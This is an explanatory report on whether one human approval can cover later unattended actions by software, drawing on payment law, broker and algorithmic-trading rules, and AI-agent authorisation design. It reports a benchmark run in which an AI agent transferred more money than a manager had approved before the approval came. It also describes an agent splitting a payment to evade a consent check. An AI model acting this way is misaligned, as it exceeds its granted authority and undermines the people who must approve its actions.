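# Can one human approval cover later unattended automated decisions? Rules and evidence from finance, safety and AI agents

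## What an approval covers

An approval is a person's recorded decision to let a proposed action go ahead. For example, a manager approves an invoice, a cardholder approves a payment, or a site supervisor signs a permit before a crew starts hazardous work. The action usually follows soon afterwards, while somebody is still there to stop it. But software can store an approval for weeks and then act on it at night. An unattended action is one that a system takes when no person is present to approve or stop it. Whether an earlier approval can authorise an unattended action is an old question in payments and industrial safety. It now also arises with AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out steps toward a goal using software tools.

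### The parts of an approval

An approval's scope is the set of actions it covers. That scope depends on the approval's terms: who gave it, for which action, on what information, for what amount and recipient, until when, for how many uses, and how the person can withdraw it. People leave most of these terms unsaid. This rarely matters between two humans, since a colleague who is unsure can ask, but it matters much more when software acts on the approval.

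"Who" covers both the person who approves and whoever may act on the approval. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in the age of AI agents, says users should know which agent they are authorising, which data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do, and which actions need a separate confirmation. The approver also needs the power to approve. For example, an employee cannot validly approve a transfer that her employer does not let her make.

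It is also easy to mistake approving a goal for approving a specific action. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, contrasts the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone" with a request to publish one quiz to one student, with an opening time, a closing time and a digest of the questions (a short code that changes if anybody edits the text). Under the first instruction, the agent works out the targets, values and recipients after the person has approved it. The slides' rule is that approving a goal approves no particular way of reaching it. This design rule for engineers is stricter than much of ordinary life, where someone who sends a friend out for milk has approved a purchase without naming the brand.

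The quiz request also lists two conditions that had to hold when the person reviewed it: no student had attempted the quiz, and nobody had published it. The program checks both again just before acting and stops if either has changed. These conditions belong to the information part of an approval, which depends on what the screen shows as well as on the actual facts. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by a company founder, argues that the details a person reads should come from the same data that the executing system will enforce. An agent's assurance that a transfer is safe does not replace showing the person the recipient's name.

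*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on simulated banking work, describes a run in which an agent transferred more than a manager had approved. The manager had approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, which used Google's Gemini, then found evidence that supported releasing $51,800. It asked for approval of the larger sum, read the request while it was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved the larger sum about three minutes later. The run still scored zero, because the benchmark's rules require approval before the transfer and the first approval did not cover the larger sum. Another run, in which the agent waited for the manager, earned full reward.

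An approval with only a time limit can be reused until it expires. The example in the UT Austin slides prevents this by combining a 15-minute limit with a random code that the system accepts only once, so the system refuses a program that presents the same approval again within the 15 minutes. Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that an approval for one payment should not stay available for a later payment just because both fall within the same login session.

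Withdrawal is the hardest term of an approval to carry out. According to *Delegation Rights*, it should cancel active credentials, stop automated actions already in the queue and trigger any duty to delete data, all without closing the user's account. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that if the first agent has handed part of the job to a second, the second may keep working after the approval is withdrawn. Some effects also cannot be undone. If an agent gives a restaurant the user's address and the booking then fails, the restaurant still has the address.

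### Single-act and standing approvals

A single-act approval covers one specified action and cannot be reused after that. The EU and UK payment rule known as dynamic linking works similarly, making an authentication code specific to one amount and payee.

A standing approval covers a series or class of actions in advance, within stated limits. An example is "Buy my usual groceries from Grocer A, up to €70 a week, until the end of June." The record of a standing approval is called a mandate, and it states who may act, for what, up to what limit and until when.

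An approval without limits is open-ended permission, in which the user hands over access and trusts the agent to use it well. A fair test of whether an approval has limits is whether anyone could show that a later action fell outside it. "Handle my shopping" fails this test because it names no shop, sum or end date that could rule out a later grocery order. A user can give open-ended permission by accident, and *Delegation Rights* asks for task-specific authorisation so that permission for one workflow does not become a general licence to act inside the account.

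Single-act and standing approvals can both be interactive approvals, which a person gives while present, when the system asks. But when an agent later places an order at night under a standing mandate, a person has approved the mandate, not that particular order. Gervais objects to records that label such an action "human-approved", which implies that someone reviewed it. He considers fresh confirmation and action under an earlier delegation equally legitimate, but they leave different evidence, and he wants the record to distinguish them.

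### Authentication, consent and review

A green tick on a screen can indicate who the person is (authentication), what she agreed to (consent), or whether she examined it before agreeing (review). A system can obtain any one of these without the other two.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a US standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes authentication intent, which requires a person to respond explicitly to each authentication request. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while she is doing something else, so a face capture does not necessarily show intent. In that case, the standard requires an explicit mechanism, such as tapping a button. The tap shows that she meant to authenticate, but not that she approved a particular purchase.

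*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorisation" to mean whether policy, scope and delegation allow the requested action. An agent can hold a valid login token and still lack authority for the request it is making. In a hypothetical example from Tsipursky, a procurement employee passes an identity check and approves a purchase of machinery, with a supplier, a quantity and a maximum price on the screen. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. The identity check is still valid, but it was made for a different order, so Tsipursky would have the system stop and ask again.

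Jenkins and colleagues describe a simple process that consent used to follow, in which the user agreed to an action, the action happened, and the consent ended. An agent's task may instead involve failed attempts, fallbacks and other companies' services, none of which existed as a definite proposal when the user agreed. They argue that asking the user about every step would not solve this, because people stop reading the requests. Cookie banners have already led people to agree out of habit rather than give informed consent.

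Review is nominal when the person who signs off did not examine the decision or could not have changed it. For human oversight to be real, Jenkins and colleagues require that the responsible person can intervene, has access to the relevant facts, has the authority to act, and has procedures for escalating and remedying problems. Nominal review is hard to detect from approval records because a careless click and a careful one can leave the same entry. Gervais concedes that even a well-designed process cannot prove that the person understood, was not coerced, or decided wisely.

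A person can consent today to orders that an agent will place next month, if the terms cover them, but she cannot review those orders because they do not exist yet. She can examine only the limits in advance, so the case for a standing approval depends heavily on how good those limits are.

### How an approval outlasts a chat

A chatbot can suggest a shopping list, but an agent with access to a shop's website and a saved card can also place the order. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that include one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it. It treats autonomy, the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user, as a choice separate from how capable the agent is. The user roles it describes include the approver, whom the agent contacts only when it hits an obstacle or needs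 sign-off on something consequential, and the observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency stop. A user who approves an order at noon and then shuts her laptop has less oversight than an observer for the rest of the day, though the agent may keep working.

An approval can outlast the chat session in which it was given, for example as a saved setting. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 deployed agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while running. Most commonly, the prompt lets the user save her answer for the rest of the session or permanently, with a button such as "always allow".

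Credentials and memory can also extend an approval, even when the user never chose to extend it by pressing "always allow." A login may stay active after the task that needed it. Many agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and Jenkins and colleagues observe that as this memory builds up, it becomes less closely tied to the purpose for which the system collected it. Weeks later, an agent could treat a note that the user once approved a grocery order as a reason to place another.

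*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people who use the agent OpenClaw, argues that an approval should persist within the scope the user granted, so that a run doesn't prompt her again for a step she has already authorised. The UT Austin slides start from the opposite default, that an approval lapses when it expires or when anything it covers changes, and they add that a program must never treat an operator's absence as permission. Both rules still depend on the approval's scope, and the OpenClaw study's rule gives little help where nobody has stated one.

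An agent can also ask the user for approval when it needs to act. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a standard called CIBA, in which the agent sends its request to an identity provider, the provider pushes a prompt to the user's device, and the agent receives its access token after she approves there. If she answers, an action that would have been unattended gets an interactive approval. Reliably tying agents' actions back to a human authorisation remains unfinished work. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to do it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST.

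### Ana's three orders

Suppose Ana is chatting with an agent that can shop online with her saved card. It proposes a €60 order from Grocer A, and she approves it while at the screen. She sets no end date or margin for price changes, and doesn't mention repeat orders or other shops. Then she goes out. The agent still has the card and the record of the chat, so it could technically place any of the orders below. Each is a separate continuation of the story.

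(a) *The €60 order is repeated.* The shop, basket and price all match what Ana approved. Her approval may have been for orders of this kind, or for one order only, in which case the first purchase used it up.

(b) *The approved order is still unpaid and now costs €66.* The approval is still unused, and Ana presumably still expects her food. The question is whether a 10 per cent rise is a material change, meaning one large enough that the approval no longer covers the action. Ana set no limit, so somebody also has to decide how large a rise is material.

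(c) *A €20 order from Grocer B, whom she never named.* Ana's approval covers this order three times over if she approved a level of spending on groceries, but not at all if she approved a payment to Grocer A. The order is the smallest of the three and the furthest from anything she saw.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Rule texts and decided cases can settle what the law or a regulator requires in a given place, and where a payment rule applies to Ana's order, they give the firmest answer available. They cannot show whether people read what they approve. Researchers can test this in experiments by planting errors and counting how many the approvers catch under different conditions, though participants often have less at stake than people spending their own money. Observing deployed agents shows how people use them in practice and what the software does with a stored approval, but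 it seldom isolates causes, and it cannot establish that a common practice is a good one.

Technical designs show what a system can record and what it can refuse. A signed record could show that €60 had become €66, but not whether Ana read the figure. Guidance from financial supervisors sets out what authorities expect of firms, though it is sometimes not binding. Live trials show whether an arrangement works at small scale with willing participants. Legal argument addresses cases that no rule yet decides. It can show which existing doctrine best fits an advance approval, but it is not binding until a court or legislature adopts it.

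## Payment approvals for one transaction or a series

Ana's €60 order ends in a card payment. She consents to the payment and authenticates herself with a single tap, but EU law treats consent and authentication separately. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a 2015 law, covers consent in Article 64 and authentication in Article 97, and the two articles set very different rules for later payments.

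The directive lets a payer consent to one payment or a whole series, in whatever form she and her bank have agreed. Its authentication rules are stricter. When a payer starts an electronic payment, her bank must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means verifying her by two independent elements. The elements can be something only she knows (such as a PIN), something only she has (such as her phone) or something she is (such as a fingerprint). The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which binds banks, card issuers and other payment firms.

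### One code for one payment

Article 4 of the regulation requires the two elements to produce an authentication code. The bank may accept that code only once, so it works as a single-act approval. Nobody should be able to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. The regulation allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods, so Ana may see only a fingerprint prompt in her banking app and never the code itself.

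For remote payments, Article 5 requires dynamic linking, which prevents a single-use code from being used for a different payment. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. When the code comes back, the bank must check that it matches the original amount and payee. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

Suppose Ana's app shows "€60.00 to Grocer A" and she approves it with her thumbprint. If the shop then submits a charge for €60.01, the code no longer works. Article 5 makes no exception for small or immaterial changes.

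The code covers how much Ana pays and whom she pays, but not what she buys. If Grocer A replaced her olive oil with a cheaper brand and charged the same total, the code would still be valid, so the bank's check would not catch the swap. Ana might still have a complaint against the shop.

Besides protecting the authentication code, Article 5 requires the bank to keep the amount, the payee and the information shown to the payer authentic and unaltered through every phase of authentication. Gervais calls for the same protection for the screens on which people approve an AI agent's actions.

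The regulation has special rules for two kinds of payment that do not fit the pattern of one known sum to one known payee. The first is a card payment whose final amount is not yet known, such as for a hotel stay, a hire car or a tank of fuel. PSD2 lets the bank block money on the payer's account if she has consented to the exact amount of the block, and the code is specific to that amount. The regulation's preamble describes the blocked amount as the maximum the payer has agreed to. A driver who authenticates a €150 block has approved a maximum of €150, and the final bill can be lower.

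The other rule covers batches, such as a company's monthly salary run. A single code can cover many payments if it is specific to the total and to the named payees. The wording of this rule alone does not require the code to fix each payee's share, so moving €100 from one listed employee to another would change neither the total nor the list. The bank's separate duty to protect the amounts from tampering may still apply. A batch approval comes close to a standing approval, except that every payee and the full sum must be set when the payer authenticates, so it cannot cover next month's purchases.

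The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. The version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) on the UK's legislation website in April 2026 has the same single-use code and dynamic linking rules, but the website does not include amendments made by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator.

### Later payments without a new code

An agent that shops at night cannot supply Ana's thumb. Nor can it count on a banking session that she left open, because Article 4 ends her authenticated access to the account after at most five minutes without activity. If the law treats the agent's order as a payment that Ana started, her bank has two choices: wake her up, or rely on an exemption. The exemptions most likely to matter for online shopping are these:

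| Exemption | What the payer authenticates | What the bank may then let through |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiaries (Article 13) | Creating or changing a list of payees held with her bank | Payments she starts to anyone on the list |
| Recurring transactions (Article 14) | Creating, changing or first using a series with one fixed amount and one payee | The remaining payments in that series |
| Low-value remote payments (Article 16) | Nothing in advance, though each authentication restarts the count | Payments of up to €30, within limits on the running total or number |
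| Transaction risk analysis (Article 18) | Nothing | Payments that the bank scores as low risk, below a ceiling tied to its fraud rate |

The exemption for recurring transactions suits rent or a fixed monthly subscription. It is of little use for weekly groceries because the total is almost never the same twice. A payer who changes the series has to authenticate again.

Trusted beneficiary lists are much looser because the payer fixes only who may receive money. Article 13 sets no maximum sum, frequency limit or end date. If Ana puts Grocer A on her list, her bank may skip authentication for a €600 order just as it may for a €60 one. The bank must still run the fraud monitoring that Article 2 requires, which takes the amount of each payment into account.

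The low-value exemption covers payments of up to €30 that also meet one of two conditions. Either the payer's earlier remote payments since her last authentication total no more than €100, or there have been no more than five of them. In a series of €30 orders, a bank that applies the €100 limit can exempt the fourth, because the earlier ones total €90, but not the fifth, because they then total €120. A bank that counts payments can exempt the first six, since only five come before the sixth. On the literal wording, €180 could therefore leave the account before the bank has to ask Ana to authenticate again.

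Transaction risk analysis requires no earlier action by the payer. The bank scores each payment in real time, looking for unusual spending, signs of malware, an unusual location or unfamiliar information about the payer's device or software. If the bank's fraud rate for a type of payment and range of amounts stays above the reference rate for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for those payments. An agent's order from a data centre at three in the morning could plausibly be scored as abnormal, even if the payer requested it.

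All of these exemptions let the bank skip authenticating the payer, but they don't require it to. An agent that relies on an exemption therefore has to handle a refusal, and the user may get a prompt even if she thought her earlier approval was enough.

### Payments that the merchant triggers

Streaming services and gyms usually use merchant-initiated transactions instead. The customer agrees once to let the business charge her card, and the business then initiates each charge itself. The EU's authentication duty applies to payments that the payer initiates, so it does not cover charges that the payee alone initiates.

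PSD2 never defined this kind of payment, and businesses have stretched the idea. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final compromise text of the law meant to replace much of PSD2, notes "abusive reliance" on the category and defines it. Under the definition, the payer must have given the payee a mandate to place one or more payment orders, based on an agreement between them for products or services, and the payer does not need to take a specific action to trigger each charge. The payer goes through strong authentication when setting up the mandate, but not for the charges that follow.

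This is a full standing approval, and it can leave the amount open. PSD2 partly offsets this with a refund right in Article 76 for payments the payer authorised. She can get her money back if her authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, the contract terms and the circumstances. Article 77 gives her eight weeks from the debit to ask, and the bank ten business days to pay or explain its refusal.

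Payers have a stronger right with direct debits in euro, because they can claim the money back within the eight weeks without giving a reason. The Council's text would bring merchant-initiated card charges closer to direct debits in other respects, but it keeps this refund right for direct debits only. Someone who lets a grocer charge her card every week therefore has less protection against a surprising bill than someone who lets the same grocer debit her bank account.

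The refund right replaces a check before the payment with a check after it. This seems reasonable for an electricity bill, where the customer knows roughly what to expect and the company will still be in business next month. It works less well when payers don't look at their statements.

### Why an exemption does not supply consent

Each exemption in the table above lets the bank skip its check on who is paying, but Article 64 of PSD2 still requires the payer's consent and treats a payment without it as unauthorised. For example, a thief who taps a stolen card for a €15 lunch may well not be asked to authenticate, because small contactless payments have their own exemption, but the cardholder has not consented to the payment.

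Article 19 of the regulation requires banks to count unauthorised payments that went through under an exemption when they calculate their fraud rates. Using an exemption therefore does not make a payment authorised.

PSD2 also puts much of the risk of a skipped check on the bank. If a payer denies having authorised a payment, Article 72 makes the bank prove that it was authenticated, correctly recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss from a lost or stolen card, and more if she was grossly negligent. But under Article 74 she bears none of the loss if the bank did not require strong authentication, unless she acted fraudulently.

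A payment can also have a valid code without the payer's consent. Under Article 72, a record that someone used the card or the app is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. A valid code is good evidence of consent, but a court may still examine whether the payer consented.

The payer can also withdraw consent to a series of payments. Under Article 64, every later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised, even if the merchant's system still holds a working card number.

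### Ana's three orders under EU rules

Assume that Ana has a European card, that she authenticated the €60 payment in her banking app, and that the law treats whatever the agent orders as a payment started in her name. (The last assumption is open to argument.)

The repeat of the €60 order cannot use Ana's first code, because the bank has already accepted it. The recurring exemption does not apply because she never set up a series, and the low-value exemption does not apply because €60 is over the ceiling. The payment could still go through if she had listed Grocer A as a trusted beneficiary, or if the bank scored the order as low risk. Consent would then be the harder problem, because she approved one order and did not mention another. The better reading is that the repeat is unauthorised unless someone can show she agreed to a series. Even a chat message reading "do this every week" would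 leave some doubt, because PSD2 requires consent in the form she agreed with her bank, and her bank took no part in the chat.

Any change counts as material for the code, so the agent needs a new one from Ana for the order that rose to €66. The agent might try to avoid this by paying €60 with the existing code and sending the other €6 as a separate low-value payment. The bank could accept both without asking her anything, but she consented to €60 in total, so the other €6 would still lack her consent.

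Grocer A could have avoided the problem by asking Ana at the start to authenticate a block of, say, €70 to allow for price changes. The €66 would then have been within what she approved. The simplest lesson for agents from the payment rules is to request approval for a maximum while the person is still there if the final price is uncertain.

Ana's code can't be used for the €20 order from Grocer B, because it names another payee. Yet of the three payments, this one is the most likely to go through without a code, because it is under €30 and her authentication of the €60 order has just reset the low-value count to zero. It is also the order furthest from anything Ana saw and the one she least clearly consented to, so she would have good grounds to ask her bank for the money back.

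The answers change if Ana has given Grocer A a mandate to charge her card for a weekly shop. The series then includes the repeat order and probably the €66 order too. A refund claim for the €66 order would be weak, because a person could reasonably expect a grocery bill to rise by 10 per cent. The mandate does not allow Grocer B to charge her card.

### American and Indian rules on repeated debits

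In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. (Credit cards come under different rules.) A transfer is "preauthorized" if the consumer approves it in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. She must do so in writing, with a signature or an equivalent, and the business that obtains the authorisation must give her a copy. She can stop a payment by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due.

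Under Regulation E, if the next transfer will differ from the last one or from the amount the consumer approved, the payee or the bank must send her the new amount and the date at least ten days ahead. The business may offer to notify her only when a payment falls outside an agreed range or differs from the last by more than an agreed sum. She can then decide how large a change she wants to hear about, which neither the strict EU code nor the EU test of reasonable expectation lets her do. For example, Ana could have asked to be notified of any bill over €70.

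However, an agent that buys food when the fridge runs low does not pay at regular intervals, so its orders may never fall into this category. The general definition of an unauthorised transfer then applies, and it protects the consumer much less than the European one. A transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. Ana gets the groceries in all three of her cases, and that alone would make her claim against an American bank hard to win.

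Under Regulation E, a transfer also does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her card or other means of access, unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave. Regulation E defines "person" to include companies, so a bank could apply the same reasoning to a firm whose shopping agent uses her debit card. Disputes over agents that exceed their authority include whether a court would agree and what she could recover from the firm.

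India requires more of the bank and the merchant before each payment. In August 2019 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issued a framework for electronic mandates on cards. The cardholder must complete an additional factor of authentication when she registers a mandate. She can choose a fixed or variable amount, but must set a maximum if it is variable. Her card issuer must notify her of the merchant, amount and date at least 24 hours before each debit, and she can opt out of that payment or cancel the mandate. She gets another message after the debit.

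The framework also requires fresh authentication for each payment above a cap. The Reserve Bank first set the cap at ₹2,000 per payment, then raised it to ₹5,000 from 2021 and to ₹15,000 in June 2022. In December 2023 it raised the cap to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. People tend to make these payments regularly and to established institutions, so a higher cap carries less risk than it would for general shopping.

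Of the three systems, India's comes closest to keeping a person involved in each later payment. Its 24-hour warning causes a delay that is no problem for an insurance premium, but an agent that finds a good price at midnight could not use this route to buy before morning. If the person doesn't respond to the warning, the payment goes ahead, whereas under a single-act approval it would not.

### What the Payment Services Regulation would change

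The EU is about to replace PSD2 with a directive on licensing and supervision (PSD3) and a Payment Services Regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal in November 2025. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee followed on 5 May, with 50 votes for the regulation, 2 against and 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). PwC's client briefing *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) describes the package as heading for a second-reading agreement. The full Parliament is tentatively scheduled to vote on 14 December 2026, so the text is not yet law as of early October.

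The Council of the European Union's text keeps PSD2's rule that a payment or a series of payments is authorised only with the payer's consent, and its preamble states that the requirements for strong authentication should not change substantially. The text is more explicit than PSD2 about interference. A payment does not count as authorised if a third party started or modified it without the payer's consent. An agent that raised a payment from €60 to €66 without that consent might fit this description, if the company behind the agent counts as a third party.

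The draft is also more explicit that the bank's use of strong authentication is not necessarily enough to show that the payer authorised the payment. Before deciding against her, the bank would have to ask for her account of the events leading up to the payment. She would have 18 months from the debit to report a problem, up from 13 under PSD2.

Spending limits are the most useful addition for payments made by agents. Banks would have to let customers set a maximum per payment or per period, with different limits for different cards and payment methods, and refuse any payment order that would exceed a limit. Ana could keep a separate card for her agent with a limit of €70 a week, which the bank would enforce however the agent interpreted her wishes.

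Raising a limit remotely would take effect only after a delay, set at four hours unless the customer changes it or opts out, and the bank must notify the customer as soon as someone requests the increase. The delay is meant to stop fraudsters who talk victims into raising their limits and then empty the account. It would work equally well against software that tried to increase its own budget. But a limit, like an exemption, does not establish consent. For example, the €20 order from Grocer B is within the €70 limit, which Ana set with Grocer A in mind.

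Customers would also get a dashboard in their banking app, listing the continuing permissions they have given to licensed services that read their accounts or start payments from them. Each entry would show the service's name, the account, the purpose and the period of validity, and the customer could withdraw access there at any time. The dashboard would not list one-off payments. On the article's wording, it would also omit mandates that allow a merchant such as a grocer to charge a card, although these are among the most common standing approvals.

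A company that wanted to run a shopping agent could seek a licence as a payment initiation service, a business that places payment orders from a customer's account at another bank. It could not alter the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. The customer's bank would not be allowed to check the consent the customer had given the service. In a dispute, the service, which is best placed to know what the customer said, would have to prove that the payment was authorised within its own part of the process. If it were liable, it would have to repay the bank.

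The text would also let a payer's bank send recurring transfers of varying amounts at a merchant's request, without new authentication each time. The payer and merchant must have agreed on the frequency and the amounts, and the payer must have used strong authentication to set up a matching instruction with her bank. This would suit a weekly grocery bill better than the present exemption for fixed sums. Under the preamble, it would be available from the day the regulation enters into force.

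These rules don't give AI agents a legal category of their own. In the regulation, an "agent" is a business that acts for a payment institution, and a "mandate" authorises the payee to collect money. Ana's instruction to her AI agent to spend up to €70 a week is a mandate in the everyday sense, but it authorises a buyer, and the regulation has no term for that. Designers of signed agent mandates are trying to fill this gap with records that a shop or bank could check.

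The definition of a merchant-initiated transaction also fits agent purchases awkwardly. It covers charges that need no specific action by the payer to trigger them, and the preamble refers to payments made without any involvement of the payer. A weekly box that Grocer A picks and charges for meets that description. If Ana's agent chooses a basket and presses "buy", it seems more natural to treat that action as Ana's, because if it was nobody's, it is hard to see what the grocer is charging for. The payment is then hers, and the bank must authenticate her or find an exemption. Oddly, this means that the more decisions an agent makes for its user, the less its purchases resemble the payments that European law allows to run unattended.

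### Whether payers read what they approve

Article 5 requires the bank to make the payer "aware" of the amount and the payee. A bank can meet that duty by showing both on the screen, and the regulation does not require it to check whether the payer looked at them.

The figures that banks must collect under Article 21 do not show whether payers check what they approve. They cover the value of fraudulent payments, the average size of payments and how often banks use each exemption. Nobody has to record how long the payer spent on the screen, or test whether she would have noticed a wrong amount. The Council's text cites a Commission evaluation which found that strong authentication has been highly successful in reducing fraud. But the rule could have this effect even if payers read nothing, since a thief who lacks the victim's phone fails whether or not the victim is attentive.

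The same text gives some reason to doubt that payers understand everything they authenticate. It describes fraudsters who take control of the whole consent process, including strong authentication. In some cases, the customer herself pressed the real button on a screen that met the rules, but believed she was doing something else.

Later checks have the same weakness. The eight-week refund right protects only people who examine their statements, and an advance notice protects only people who open it. An Indian cardholder who does nothing after the 24-hour message may have read it and accepted the payment, or may never have seen it. The debit goes through in both cases.

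## Approval of trades and trading algorithms

A customer can let a stockbroker choose which shares to buy, much as a shopper might let an AI agent choose groceries. American rules still require the broker's firm to approve every order in such an account. That is impractical when software sends thousands of orders a minute, so newer rules require approval of the software and limit what it can send to the market.

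### Discretion over a customer's account

A broker has discretion when he can decide what to buy or sell without asking the customer first. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, allows this only if the customer has authorised one or more named individuals in writing beforehand and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The customer's authorisation is a standing approval, but it doesn't extend to colleagues who aren't named.

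The firm must then approve each discretionary order "promptly in writing". The rule refers to orders that the broker has entered, so the firm can approve an order after it has gone out. This is closer to an inspection than to advance approval, and the customer takes no part in it.

The firm must also review discretionary accounts at frequent intervals for trades that are excessive in size or frequency given the customer's resources. A broker who earns commission makes more money by trading more. A supervisor who approved trades one at a time could miss excessive trading, because each of forty trades in a month might look sensible by itself.

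A broker needs no written authority for the narrower discretion to choose the price and timing of a customer's order for a definite amount of a specified security. This discretion lasts only until the end of the business day on which the customer grants it, unless she signs and dates a specific instruction to the contrary. Institutional customers can leave some orders open for longer. For example, if a customer phones at 11:00 to order 100 shares in one company and leaves the timing to the broker, he can buy them at 15:00 but not the next morning.

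This default sets an end date when the customer hasn't given one, and Ana didn't give one either. Under a similar rule for shopping, her agent could place the approved order later the same day, and could pay €66 for it if she had left the price open. The next morning it would have to ask her again. The €20 order from Grocer B would need the fuller written authority, because Ana never chose that shop.

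The rule lets a firm treat silence as agreement in one situation, when it moves customers in bulk from one money market fund to another after an event such as a merger of funds. The firm must first send each customer a comparison of the fees and a prospectus, then wait at least 30 days for objections. India's card rules, by comparison, give cardholders 24 hours to object.

As of August 2026, the latest change in FINRA's amendment history for the rule took effect on 8 May 2019. The main duties are older, since a 2015 FINRA notice describes the same written authority and prompt approval in Rule 2510 of NASD, FINRA's predecessor. The requirement to name an individual fits software poorly, and FINRA has made separate statements about AI agents.

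### Approving the algorithm

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer decides any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, other than where to send it.

Some firms have a trader authorise each algorithm-generated order before it goes out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, says in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that this doesn't take firms outside the rules, because the algorithm still determined the order. These firms must therefore still test their software.

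Suppose a firm builds a program that sells large shareholdings in small pieces. The regulation requires the firm to test the program away from its live systems and check that it communicates properly with the exchange. The tests must ensure that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off when necessary. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its deployment.

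Before the program starts trading, the firm must also limit the number of securities the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of trading venues it uses. The regulation's preamble calls for "cautious" limits. The authorisation and the limits work much like a mandate, since they define what the program may do and how much. They set no time limit, but every year the firm must re-examine its algorithms and its approval process, and senior management must approve the resulting report.

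A substantial update needs a new authorisation. A designated person must review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, and bigger changes need a deeper review. The firm's records must show what each material change to the software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

Under the payment rules, a one-cent difference invalidates a code, but software changes have no comparable unit of measurement. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new pricing rules, a different data feed and the retraining of a machine-learning component. Read literally, this definition covers almost every edit, so firms have to use judgement. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Similarly, an agent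 that buys groceries can miss a large overall price increase if it compares each week's price only with the previous week's.

Nobody has to approve the individual orders, but while the firm is sending them, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor its activity in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it can't reverse completed trades. Someone is therefore on duty who can stop the orders, unlike when an agent makes an unattended purchase at three in the morning.

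According to the law firm CMS, in *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found in a sample of trading firms that most understood the rules but that their compliance varied significantly. ESMA's 2024 exercise with national regulators similarly found that most firms had built checks on orders into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

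### Releasing an order that the controls have blocked

Article 15 of the European Commission's regulation requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. These include limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages the firm sends to a venue. The article also covers cases where an algorithm's order exceeds its limits but the firm still wants to place it.

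The firm needs a special procedure to submit an order that these controls have blocked. It may use the procedure only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the submission, and a designated individual must authorise it.

For example, suppose an algorithm has a limit of €1 million per order, and a client wants to sell €1.4 million of shares at once. The control blocks the order. The risk team checks that the order is genuine and that the firm can bear the risk, and then the designated person lets it through. The limit stays at €1 million, so the control will block the next €1.4 million order too.

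Article 15 lets an algorithm run under a standing approval while it stays within its limits, but an order beyond them needs a single-act approval from people who are present. This seems a sensible model for AI agents because the user has to review only the unusual cases. In the *Bank-World* run where an agent transferred too much, such a control would have held the transfer until the manager answered.

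The article also requires the system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This applies even if nothing has gone wrong, because the software has run long enough without anyone deciding that it should continue.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A soft block warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, and the trader can override it. ESMA recommends that overriding it require some active input, such as retyping the order details. Retyping is presumably harder to do out of habit than clicking "OK", though a trader could still retype a wrong number without thinking.

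Traders must not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limits behind it. They also must not be able to avoid the block by splitting the order. ESMA expects firms to check both the size of the original order and the running total of its pieces. A shopping agent that paid €60 with Ana's code and sent the other €6 separately would fail this kind of check.

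### American limits on market access

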